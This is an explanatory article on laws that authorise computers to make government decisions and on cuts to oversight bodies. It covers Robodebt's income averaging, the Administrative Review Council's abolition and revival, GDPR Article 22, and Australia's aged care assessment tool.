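# Laws that give automated systems more decision-making power, and cuts to the bodies that oversee them

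## How a law hands a decision to a machine, and who is supposed to check it

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person, or to determine its outcome, with little or no human judgement. Governments use it for tasks such as calculating benefit rates and registering business names. Much of it is old, and much of it is not artificial intelligence. Australian law, for example, has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001. More recently, lawmakers in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States have changed, or proposed to change, the rules on what a computer may decide, usually promising savings, speed or consistency. Some governments have also closed, shrunk or delayed the bodies and duties meant to check official decisions.

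### One claim, from data to appeal

Suppose a woman in Australia claims a social security payment and uploads her identity documents and a statement of her income. A program uses her date of birth to check that she is over 18 and works out her rate from a formula in the legislation. It then starts the payment or sends a refusal, without any official opening the file. The program may act again later without a new claim. The *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* provides for an automatic rate reduction when a recipient's partner starts to receive a pension or benefit, and for changes to payments by computer after such a reduction.

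If she thinks the result is wrong, she can first ask for internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision, usually through a more senior officer. She can then seek merits review, in which an outside tribunal, such as Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, takes the place of the original decision-maker and can substitute a better decision. Finally, she can seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful. The court will leave a harsh or unwise decision standing if the agency had the power to make it and followed the law. In some systems the order is compulsory. Under the United States social security rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, for example, a claimant gains the right to judicial review only after completing all the necessary administrative steps.

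All of these routes begin with the claimant noticing the error and objecting to it, but she may not know that a computer decided her case.

### Rules, learned patterns and room for judgement

The program in this example is rule-based. Its programmers wrote each step in advance as "if this, then that", and the same facts always produce the same answer. Most automated decision-making in Australia's federal government is of this relatively simple kind, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper by the Attorney-General's Department on a possible general law.

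A machine-learning system gets its rules from patterns in a large number of past cases and uses them to predict the answer in a new one. The department imagines a payment that is due whenever an application serves "a charitable purpose". A learning system would use the decisions on earlier applications to predict whether a new one qualifies. Such a system can handle more factors and messier facts than a rule-based one. But it can also reproduce the biases of the officials who made the earlier decisions, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

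A mistake in a written rule affects everyone the rule applies to, perhaps thousands of people in a day, but an outsider who can read the rule has a fair chance of finding it. Bias in a learned model may show up only when somebody compares outcomes across groups. Opinions differ on how serious a drawback this is. In its chapter on *Automated decision-making*, an Australian Senate committee cites the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel's view that a machine's bias can at least be measured, unlike a human's. It also cites a warning from a national research centre on the subject that attempts to control bias at the level of output have not yet proved effective.

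A second distinction is whether the law leaves room for judgement, whatever the technology. Whether a claimant is over 18 has one right answer, but deciding whether she has made "reasonable efforts", or is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence, takes judgement. Decisions that leave room for judgement are called discretionary. Both examples come from the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills. An official with a discretion has to consider the individual case, and a program that applies preset criteria to everybody prevents that. Lawyers call this a fetter on the discretion, and OPC warns agencies that Senate committees will look for it in any bill that authorises automation.

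### Why a computer needs a statute

Legislation normally gives a power to a named office-holder, who delegates it to other people. For example, Australian tax law allows the Commissioner of Taxation to cancel the interest on a late tax debt in certain circumstances. The Commissioner delegated that power to Deputy Commissioners, and an officer in the Hobart tax office had authority to use it in a Deputy Commissioner's name. A program can't exercise such a power unless parliament provides for it, so the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) tells agencies that a system needs "express legislative authority" before it makes an administrative decision under legislation. Purely clerical automation, such as routing a ministry's letters to the right desk, doesn't need this authority.

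A dispute over that same tax power shows what can happen when a computer's output differs from what an official intended. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The officer in Hobart entered some information into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, a sum "inclusive of" estimated interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more.

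In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so he had not decided to cancel it, regardless of the letter's wording. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair but thought the facts unusual. Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that they would stay unusual. He wrote that agencies already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, likewise argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word.

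*Pintarich* concerned an official who used a badly chosen template, so it does not settle the legal status of a decision that a computer makes alone. But it shows that if a legal decision requires a human conclusion, an output that nobody thought about may not be a decision at all. The agency may then be unable to enforce it, and the citizen unable to rely on it.

Parliaments deal with this risk through a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the legal decision of a named official. Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953* is a full example. It allows the health minister, the head of the department and the chief executive of Medicare (the public health insurance scheme) to arrange for computer programs to act for them. When a program acts, the law treats the official who arranged for its use as having acted. That official may substitute a new decision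 if satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect.

In the first step, the programs may serve "any purposes" for which the official may or must take administrative action under that part of the Act, and nothing in the section confines them to decisions with one right answer. The third step is narrower. The official "may" correct a program's decision only if it was incorrect, and need not do so even then. That test works better for a wrong birth date than for a judgement call on which reasonable officials could differ. The Attorney-General's Department notes that, for discretionary decisions, it would be more suitable to let the official replace an undesirable outcome with a preferable one.

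A deeming provision gives the person affected a decision she can appeal. The law treats that decision as made by an accountable official, but the official may never have seen her file.

Laws elsewhere delegate decisions differently. Since 1998, a section of British benefits law headed *Use of computers* has allowed "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make an official's decisions, without treating the officer as having made them. Australia authorises automated decisions through separate Acts. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 of them, only some of which include safeguards. In July 2026 the government was still planning a general framework to replace these separate provisions, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

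### The European starting point: Article 22

European data protection law starts instead from a person's right to stay out of certain automated decisions. The idea goes back to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive made it general. Its best-known form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018.

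In its original wording, Article 22 gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusal of a social benefit is a legal effect. Refusal of an online credit application is the regulation's own example of a similarly significant one. The right falls away in three situations:

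- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it, and that law also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and only with safeguards.

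The minimum list of safeguards does not apply to the second exception, which is the one governments mostly need. A parliament that authorises an automated system to decide benefit claims must provide "suitable measures", but Article 22 lets that parliament decide what they are. So even in its original form, the article restrained private companies more tightly than it restrained legislators.

Article 22 also covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, meaning that no human is meaningfully involved. An organisation could try to avoid the article by having a clerk approve every output. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in 2017 guidelines that required human involvement to be "not a token review". They also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. In 2023 the EU's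 Court of Justice extended the article to companies that calculate credit scores, in cases where a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

### A human in the process and a reviewer outside it

Meaningful human involvement means that a person has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Many arrangements fall short of this. The practices in the department's survey range from officials deciding cases using data that a computer has only retrieved to officials signing a computer's recommended decision without significant analysis.

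*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these arrangements by what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can issue, the human is a "gate". A mandatory signature is a gate even when the official signs everything. If the decision issues anyway, but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is a "switch". The substitution power in the *National Health Act 1953* is a weak switch, since the official can correct a decision after the program has made it but has no duty to check it. In legal terms, it is an override, which is a power to replace the system's output before or after it takes effect. An override has to exist in practice as well as on paper, and Baum and Laux insist that a human in the right position in the process must also have the capacity to intervene.

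Officials may well sign everything the system gives them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, and researchers have tested human reviewers for it in experiments. Baum and Laux add that a person who understands a case only through the system's presentation of it has not formed an independent judgement, at whatever stage they are involved.

An independent oversight body is a tribunal, ombudsman, auditor, regulator or inspectorate that the agency it checks does not control. For example, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) oversees privacy and freedom of information in federal agencies. The official who approves the computer's recommendations works to the agency's targets and follows its reading of the law. If that reading is wrong, even a conscientious official will apply it, but a tribunal can reject it. Article 22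 does not provide this independence, because the human intervention it guarantees comes from the organisation that made the decision.

Tribunals review only the decisions that people appeal, so a claimant can win her case while the same fault keeps producing wrong decisions for people who don't appeal. Australia's Attorney-General's Department concedes that Robodebt, the country's unlawful automated welfare debt scheme, caused considerable harm before appeals could stop it. The remedy is a systemic audit, which examines many decisions together to find errors that single appeals miss. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, asked the Parliament of Australia inquiry for random audits by humans, with particular attention to groups who cannot easily get a lawyer. Auditors need access to the system and funding to do the work.

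### Four changes to a law or a budget

Legislators can authorise a machine to decide, typically with a deeming provision. This alone may do little harm and some good. The department's case for automation rests partly on a 2004 finding that human officials make mistakes because legislation is complex and keeps changing, staff turn over quickly and work piles up. A well-built program could treat similar cases the same way and answer immediately. The department describes what automation can do but gives no measured savings.

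They can remove the human step or the override. This is also defensible when a decision follows mechanically from fixed facts, because, as the department points out, sending every refusal to an official then adds cost and delay without changing any outcome. It is much harder to defend when the decision requires judgement or the facts in the database are unreliable.

A statute can narrow the routes of review, for example by preventing the tribunal from reviewing a decision and leaving only internal review and the courts. The claimant can then still argue that the decision was unlawful, but nobody outside the agency can find that a lawful decision was wrong.

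Finally, a government can close or defund the overseer, or delay the duty that the overseer was going to enforce. It can do this without mentioning computers, and it may not need to change the law on how decisions are made. Cutting a budget, leaving a post unfilled or postponing a starting date can be enough. Of the four changes, this is the hardest for an affected person to see, because her formal rights stay the same.

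Ministers tend to explain all four as ways to save money or time or to remove duplication. Presenting a measure this way is called efficiency framing. The term does not imply that the claim is false. Some checks do duplicate one another, and a slow correct decision can hurt a claimant as much as a quick wrong one. But a saving is a factual claim that can be checked by measurement.

### Five questions for every case

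1. **What may the machine now decide?** The wording of the authorising clause matters more than the minister's description of it, above all on whether it reaches discretionary decisions and whether it admits systems that learn.
2. **Who can override it?** The answer should name a person, the grounds on which that person may act, and whether they can act before the decision takes effect.
3. **Who outside the agency can review it?** A tribunal that can substitute its own decision offers much more than a court that can only test legality.
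4. **What saving did the government claim, and did anyone measure it?** A forecast in a budget paper is not a result, and a full account would include the cost of correcting mistakes.
5. **What happened to the overseer?** It may have kept its powers and lost its staff.

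## Robodebt and the abolition of Australia's Administrative Review Council

Robodebt is the popular name for the computer system that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, ran it through Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. Another department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for the policy. The system's central calculation was a division by 26. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

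The government used that division to raise hundreds of thousands of debts that had no legal basis. In the May 2015 budget, which also included Robodebt, it announced that it would abolish the Administrative Review Council, a small expert body that advised ministers on whether the system for reviewing official decisions was working. Critics have connected the two events, and the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt partly agreed with them. But other reviewers were still working, and tribunal members had found the fault by 2017. The department continued despite their findings.

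### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink works out benefits by the fortnight. A recipient reports what she earned in each fortnight, and above a certain amount her benefit falls as her earnings rise. The Australian Taxation Office also records her income, but as a total for the year. Robodebt began by comparing the two sets of records. If they differed, Centrelink sent her a letter, email or online message telling her to check, confirm or update her income, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), sent to the people affected.

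If a recipient replied with payslips, Centrelink could recalculate from real figures. If not, the program used income averaging, which spread the tax office's total evenly over the year and treated the result as the recipient's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a recipient earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and spent the other 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000. The program would divide that by 26 and treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those she spent on benefit. The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Suppose, for illustration, that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The program would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights and would issue a demand for A$2,600,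 although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same invented test, someone who drew benefit all year and didn't report earnings of A$200 every second fortnight was overpaid A$650. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the free amount, so averaging finds no debt. Both errors occur because an annual total doesn't show when the money came in. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year round, and people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to be among them. The government should have known this. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) points out that government departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable incomes.

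Normally an agency that claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt instead required recipients to disprove the averaged figure with their own evidence, sometimes from years earlier. In 2016 parliament also removed a six-year limit on legal proceedings to recover benefit debts, so former recipients could need their payslips indefinitely.

Under Robodebt, no official had to examine a person's file and reach a conclusion before the demand went out. Parts of the process were older than Robodebt, but *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), by IPAA Queensland, a professional institute for public administration, notes that the department had never before used them on this scale, over such long periods or with so much automation. Some people paid. For others, the government sent debt collectors or took the money from their tax refunds.

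Since 2001, section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* had allowed the head of the department, the Secretary, to use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions, so the government did not need a new automation law for Robodebt. The section simply deems a computer's decision to be the Secretary's and gives no power to correct a wrong one. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, examined 35 federal Acts with clauses that let computers make decisions and found that most had passed with little or no debate. They read section 6A as covering discretionary decisions as well as mechanical ones.

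But even a clause this broad gives a program only the powers the Secretary already has. The Secretary had no power to raise a debt without evidence that the person owed it, so the program had no power to do so either.

### What the scheme was worth, and what it cost

Cabinet approved Robodebt as a 2015–16 budget measure, expecting the government to recover money. Any forecast that included debts calculated by averaging income included money that nobody owed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* recorded a finding that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such budget measures and give them to the finance department to test.

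According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. He repeatedly ruled against the scheme as a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 450,000 people.

The government has since refunded or cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. IPAA Queensland puts the refunds at A$746 million, paid to 381,000 people, but lists the A$1.751 billion as cancelled debts alone. Carney includes the refunds in that figure, and his reading fits the later totals better. Two class action settlements added A$112 million and A$548.5 million, bringing the sum to A$2.41 billion. Press reports put the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

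On Carney's reading, about A$1 billion of that headline figure consists of cancelled debts that the government should never have claimed, and the refunds returned people's own money. The scheme's additional cost to the public was A$660.5 million in settlements, not counting staff, debt collectors and inquiries.

The first settlement ended a class action that Katherine Prygodicz and others brought in 2019, after Centrelink twice pursued her for a debt of more than A$14,000. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the terms the court approved on 11 June 2021. The A$112 million covered interest for some of the group and everyone's legal costs, and the government agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

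The Royal Commission then revealed evidence that the claimants' lawyers did not have when they settled. In 2024 two members of the group applied for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that it was not fair and reasonable in light of that evidence. The government settled again in September 2025, without admitting liability, and the Federal Court approved the terms on 23 June 2026. The new settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation, up to A$13.5 million covers legal costs and up to A$60 million covers administration. The applicants proposed to give A$71.25 million of the compensation to the firm that had financed the case. If the rest were divided equally among the roughly 125,000 people who registered, each would receive about A$3,200.

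Few will receive exactly that, because claimants can choose either a fixed sum, for which the court's notice gave a range of A$350 to A$1,750, or an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected payment dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed sums and from mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began, for the individually assessed ones.

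Some recipients had gone without food, and some had killed themselves. At the approval hearing, Justice Jonathan Beach thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

### The overseers, meanwhile

The Administrative Review Council first met in December 1976. Its members included the president of the federal appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, outside experts and, later, the Information Commissioner. Its job was to monitor the whole system of review, not to decide individual cases. Its remit included tribunals, the courts' power of review and the discretions that parliament gave to officials, according to AUSPUBLAW's *The Kerr Report's vision for the Administrative Review Council* (2021). The Council could also recommend what kind of oversight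 a new discretion needed.

In 2004 the Council published a report on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department still uses the report's finding about complex legislation and human error to argue for automation. But the Council's main recommendation, as Jobberns and Guihot recount, was that a computer should make the final decision only where the decision involved no discretion. The Council also foresaw that agencies might use neural networks. Its report became the basis of the official 2007 guide to automation, and Senate committees still rely on it when they examine bills.

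A department could have claimed that Robodebt passed the Council's test, because calculating a benefit from known fortnightly earnings involves no discretion. The fault was that the department did not know those earnings. Deciding whether an annual figure is good enough evidence of a fortnightly one requires judgement, and on that view the 2004 advice, which had no legal force, was against letting a program decide.

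On 11 May 2015 the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, announced that the government would abolish the Council and that the Attorney-General's Department would take over any continuing functions. The Minister for Finance's *Smaller government transforming public sector* (2015) gives a total saving of A$54.2 million over five years from efficiencies across the whole Attorney-General's portfolio. Coombs, in a briefing for the parliamentary library, found no separate figure for the Council in the department's annual reports, so outsiders could not check how much abolishing it would save. The Council was already weak before the government closed it. Coombs found that a national audit commission had recommended folding it into the department in 2014, and that it had apparently not produced an annual report since 2011–12.

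Administrative lawyers objected at once. Boughey and Weeks (2015), in *Australian Government scraps peak administrative law advisory body*, expected most of their colleagues to call the decision "foolish", "short-sighted" or "imprudent". The constitutional lawyer George Williams said that moving the Council's independent functions into a department was no proper substitute, because a department would then advise on whether checks on departments were adequate. Although a budget decision stopped the Council's work, Parliament never repealed the statute that required it, as Crikey, an Australian news site, reported in 2023.

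The year before, the same government had tried to abolish the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that its work would be split among the Human Rights Commission, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Attorney-General's Department. The Australian Government's *Extract from Budget Paper No. 2* allows a better estimate of the saving than is possible for the Council. Closing the office would have cut spending by A$34.4 million over four years, but the government planned to give about A$24 million of that to the bodies taking over the work, so the net saving would have been a little over A$10 million. The Ombudsman was to get no extra money.

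In 2015, Attorney-General George Brandis was still defending the plan to abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). He wrote in *OAIC letter to ART from George Brandis* that the plan would make external review "more efficient, less complicated and more effective". The office still exists, and its commissioner is still in post.

### What the remaining reviewers did

Anyone with a Robodebt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the predecessor of the Administrative Review Tribunal. Its members, including Carney, rejected income averaging in the overwhelming majority of these appeals. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney ruled that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging lacked both sufficient evidence and "simple mathematics".

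The tribunal ruled individual Robodebts unlawful, but the scheme continued because a first-level ruling does not bind the department in later cases. The department could lose to one recipient and send an averaged debt to another the same day. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, and Carney said that in his experience it "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed any of these rulings.

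The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, explained that only second-level tribunal cases were public. Because the department did not appeal the first-level rulings, it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", and the public did not know what the tribunal was finding or how often. This also kept other recipients from learning that they had a winning argument.

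Little of the tribunal's reasoning reached senior officials either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in evidence that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. Internal review is the first stage of appeal, so a recipient who complained would have gone first to a reviewer whose agency was not following the tribunal's view of the law.

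The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began investigating Robodebt on his own initiative in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, in part by leaving legal advice from 2014 out of the Department of Social Services' reply. The commission found that this was serious corrupt conduct but did not refer the official for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. The scheme continued after the Ombudsman's 2017 report.

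The Ombudsman's investigation had other problems besides deception. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reports the Royal Commission's finding that deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes had diluted the investigation. Unlike the Auditor-General, he also had no power to search an agency's computer systems for documents, so he depended on what the department chose to send him.

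In November 2019, a Federal Court order in *Amato v Commonwealth* treated a debt decision based on averaging as irrational in the legal sense, because no evidence supported it. This led the government to close the scheme in 2020. It also reduced to zero every debt raised wholly or partly through averaging. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), from Australia's banking regulator, APRA, records that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020. In 2021 Justice Murphy, who presided over the class action, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

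The court had no better argument than the tribunal had used since 2017, but the court's orders were public and it could declare the law with an authority that the department could not dismiss. The class action also combined so many claims that the government could no longer accept losing them one at a time.

### Would the Council have made a difference?

The Royal Commission's report, quoted in Brookes's *Govt revives ‘citizen watchdog’ missing in Robodebt*, said the Council "could have played an important role in exposing the deficiencies of the scheme". It reasoned that the Council could have noticed that tribunal members kept rejecting income averaging, inquired into the fairness of the department's procedures and reported directly to the minister. The tribunal's president and the Ombudsman both sat on the Council, so two people who each saw part of the problem would have had a regular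 reason to share what they knew.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would have been enough. The Council could only advise, and the government already had legal advice from 2014, warnings from outside and a growing number of tribunal rulings. Its decision to abolish the Council in the budget also showed how little it valued the Council's advice.

The class action covered notices sent from 1 July 2015, less than two months after the Council was abolished. An active Council would have had little chance to object beforehand, because it looked chiefly at powers in new and existing legislation, and the government had not asked parliament for any new power to average incomes. The tribunal rulings that could have alerted it to the problem came later, and the court order followed in November 2019. At most, a working Council could plausibly have ended the scheme perhaps two years earlier, which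 would have mattered a great deal to the people who received notices in those two years.

According to the Commission, keeping the rulings out of public view protected the departments from adverse publicity that would "certainly" have followed. If that is right, it also counts in the Council's favour, because a body with the standing to publish the tribunal's findings could have damaged the departments in a way that private rulings could not, even without any power to give orders.

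Robodebt was caused by a method with no legal basis, which officials concealed and ministers did not stop. Abolishing the Council removed the one body with a duty to look across all the cases, which probably helped the scheme to last, but it is too strong to say that cutting oversight caused Robodebt. The scheme and the abolition may also have come from the same attitude. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses the previous government of neglect and "at times open hostility" towards public institutions. That is one party's verdict on its opponents, but the response also quotes a less partisan remark by the Commissioner, that preventing a repeat "will depend on the will of the government of the day".

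### The recommendations and what became of them

Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, delivered her report on 7 July 2023. She called the scheme "crude and cruel", a phrase that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeats. Her list contains 57 recommendations. The government counted 56 and accepted all of them, some only in principle. The list has 56 numbered items, and the 57th recommendation appears to be an unnumbered proposal to end automatic secrecy for Cabinet documents.

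Three of the recommendations bear directly on automation and its overseers:

- **17.1** The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms.
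- **17.2** The government should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.
- **20.5** The government should reinstate the Administrative Review Council or something like it, and consider giving it a particular role in reviewing how federal agencies make decisions.

Under the first recommendation, an outside expert who could read Robodebt's rules would have found the division by 26 quickly, since detecting the error needed no statistics. Under the second, a systemic audit could have begun without anybody appealing. But Holmes asked the government only to "consider" these measures, which made the recommendations easy to accept. Several of her other proposals were meant to make the tribunal's rulings more widely known. She wanted the departments to have a system for bringing significant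 rulings to senior officials, and the new tribunal to publish first-level social security decisions that involve important points of law.

Parliament restored the Council first, in a law passed in May 2024 alongside the replacement of the old tribunal. The Council received about A$5 million. Its chair is Margaret Allars, a barrister and academic with 35 years in administrative law, and its other appointed members include a disability advocate and the head of an organisation for First Nations victims of family violence. The president of the new tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner also sit on it. The Council is still an advisory body, and a government that dislikes its advice could silence it, as an earlier government did.

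The Ombudsman gained stronger powers. Holmes had recommended a legal duty on department heads to use their best endeavours to assist his investigations, and a power to obtain information that matched the Auditor-General's. The government's bill included a duty to assist, made it an offence to withhold reasonable facilities and allowed investigators to enter an agency's systems remotely, unless that created an unacceptable security risk. It came with A$2.3 million over four years for the Ombudsman's complaints team. The National Anti-Corruption Commission stated in its report on Robodebt that the government had since carried out the recommendations on dealings with the Ombudsman, and it made no recommendations of its own. With such access, an investigator in 2017 could have searched for the missing legal advice himself, though he would still have needed to suspect that it existed.

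Progress on recommendation 17.1 has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department began its consultation in November 2024, 16 months after the Commission reported. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law requiring transparency, safeguards and oversight. Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, argued that advances in AI made the matter more urgent. A safeguards bill came only in 2026, the same year Australia changed its disability law.

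Carney thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct wrong decisions, but have given these priority over measures against errors that affect many people at once. The audit body proposed in recommendation 17.2 is the obvious candidate to guard against such errors. As of November 2024, the government had agreed to consider creating one, and intended to use its work on the general framework to inform its decision.

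## Australia's aged care tool and disability law, 2025 to 2026

The Australian government automated more decisions without waiting for a general framework. In November 2025 it made the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) mandatory in aged care. The tool combines a digital questionnaire with an algorithm that sets how much public money an older person may spend on care at home, and the assessors who fill in the questionnaire cannot change the amount. In August 2026 parliament amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The amendment allows computers to make decisions in the scheme, including some that require judgement.

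Neither measure depends on modern AI. The national audit office (ANAO) calls the aged care tool a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. The NDIS amendment authorises a "computer program", a term broad enough to cover both a fixed formula and a machine-learning system.

### From an interview to a funding level

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care, separate from the one on Robodebt, recommended that the government replace its several assessment schemes with one. The health department built the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) in response. *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, shows how the tool works and how officials explained the limits on overriding it.

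The assessors work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Clinical assessors can do comprehensive assessments, while non-clinical ones do only home support assessments, according to the department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). An assessment begins with an interview about the person's physical, mental and social needs. The assessor enters the answers in a web portal or an app, either directly or after writing them on a paper form. Depending on the answers, the assessor may add one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The tests in the trial version included a mobility index, a depression scale and a test of cognition for Indigenous Australians.

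The algorithm then works through three layers:

1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how well the person's needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and similar help.

Suppose two men both need help to wash and cook. The first layer treats them alike. If one has a daughter who does both jobs every day, the second layer separates them. If the other man has a further condition that makes each task harder, the third layer may separate him from a neighbour who also has no help but whose care is simpler.

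The government published the first two layers as law, in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The Rules leave out the third layer, which consists of regression equations. These are formulas that give each factor a weight, usually estimated from past cases. The same answers always produce the same result, but an outsider who read the Rules could not have calculated that result for a person with compounding factors. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026.

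The result may be that the person qualifies for no ongoing home support, for the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or for one of eight levels of the newer Support at Home program. Those levels provide from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level costs or gains her between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times commentary *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A separate algorithm sets her priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.

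### The evidence behind the formula

The department developed the classification from 22,002 assessments collected in a three-month trial from April 2023. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to check whether the data suited this purpose. Fewer than 3 per cent of the people in the trial took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests mattered.

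Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm said it had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before using it to determine anyone's funding. The department had not yet decided to what extent a human would have the final say, and the firm understood that further testing would inform that decision.

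The commentary in the Hindustan Times raises a more basic objection. It argues that the best way to build an assessment tool is to assess a large number of people, record the services they receive and find out which level of service leads to good outcomes. The writers found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need, and experts can disagree. The commentary adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the results. But errors can also offset one another in a total, and a study of outcomes would show which happens.

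### Why an assessor could not override the result

Human officials known as assessment delegates still formally approve a person's access to services under section 65 of the *Aged Care Act 2024* and set the person's funding class under section 78. But section 78 requires them to follow the criteria in the Rules. The department considers that section 81-10 prescribes those criteria so tightly that a delegate cannot approve any ongoing class other than the one the tool produces.

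The government wrote much of the tool's logic into the Rules and required the human delegate to follow them. This had the effect of an automated decision without a deeming provision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the delegate is a gate, since no decision is issued without her, but she cannot lawfully issue a different one.

The software included an override function, and the department was still working out who could use it in the last weeks before the start date. On 19 and 20 October 2025, officials were exchanging emails about possible scenarios and whether they had the legal authority. They scheduled the new assessment manual for 31 October, the day before the Act took effect. The manual limited overrides to recommendations for residential care, transition care and certain short-term programs, such as care at the end of life. An assessor could not use the function to move someone from level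 3 to level 4. Assessors who tried to override a result would be prompted to give a reason, and the department would monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts.

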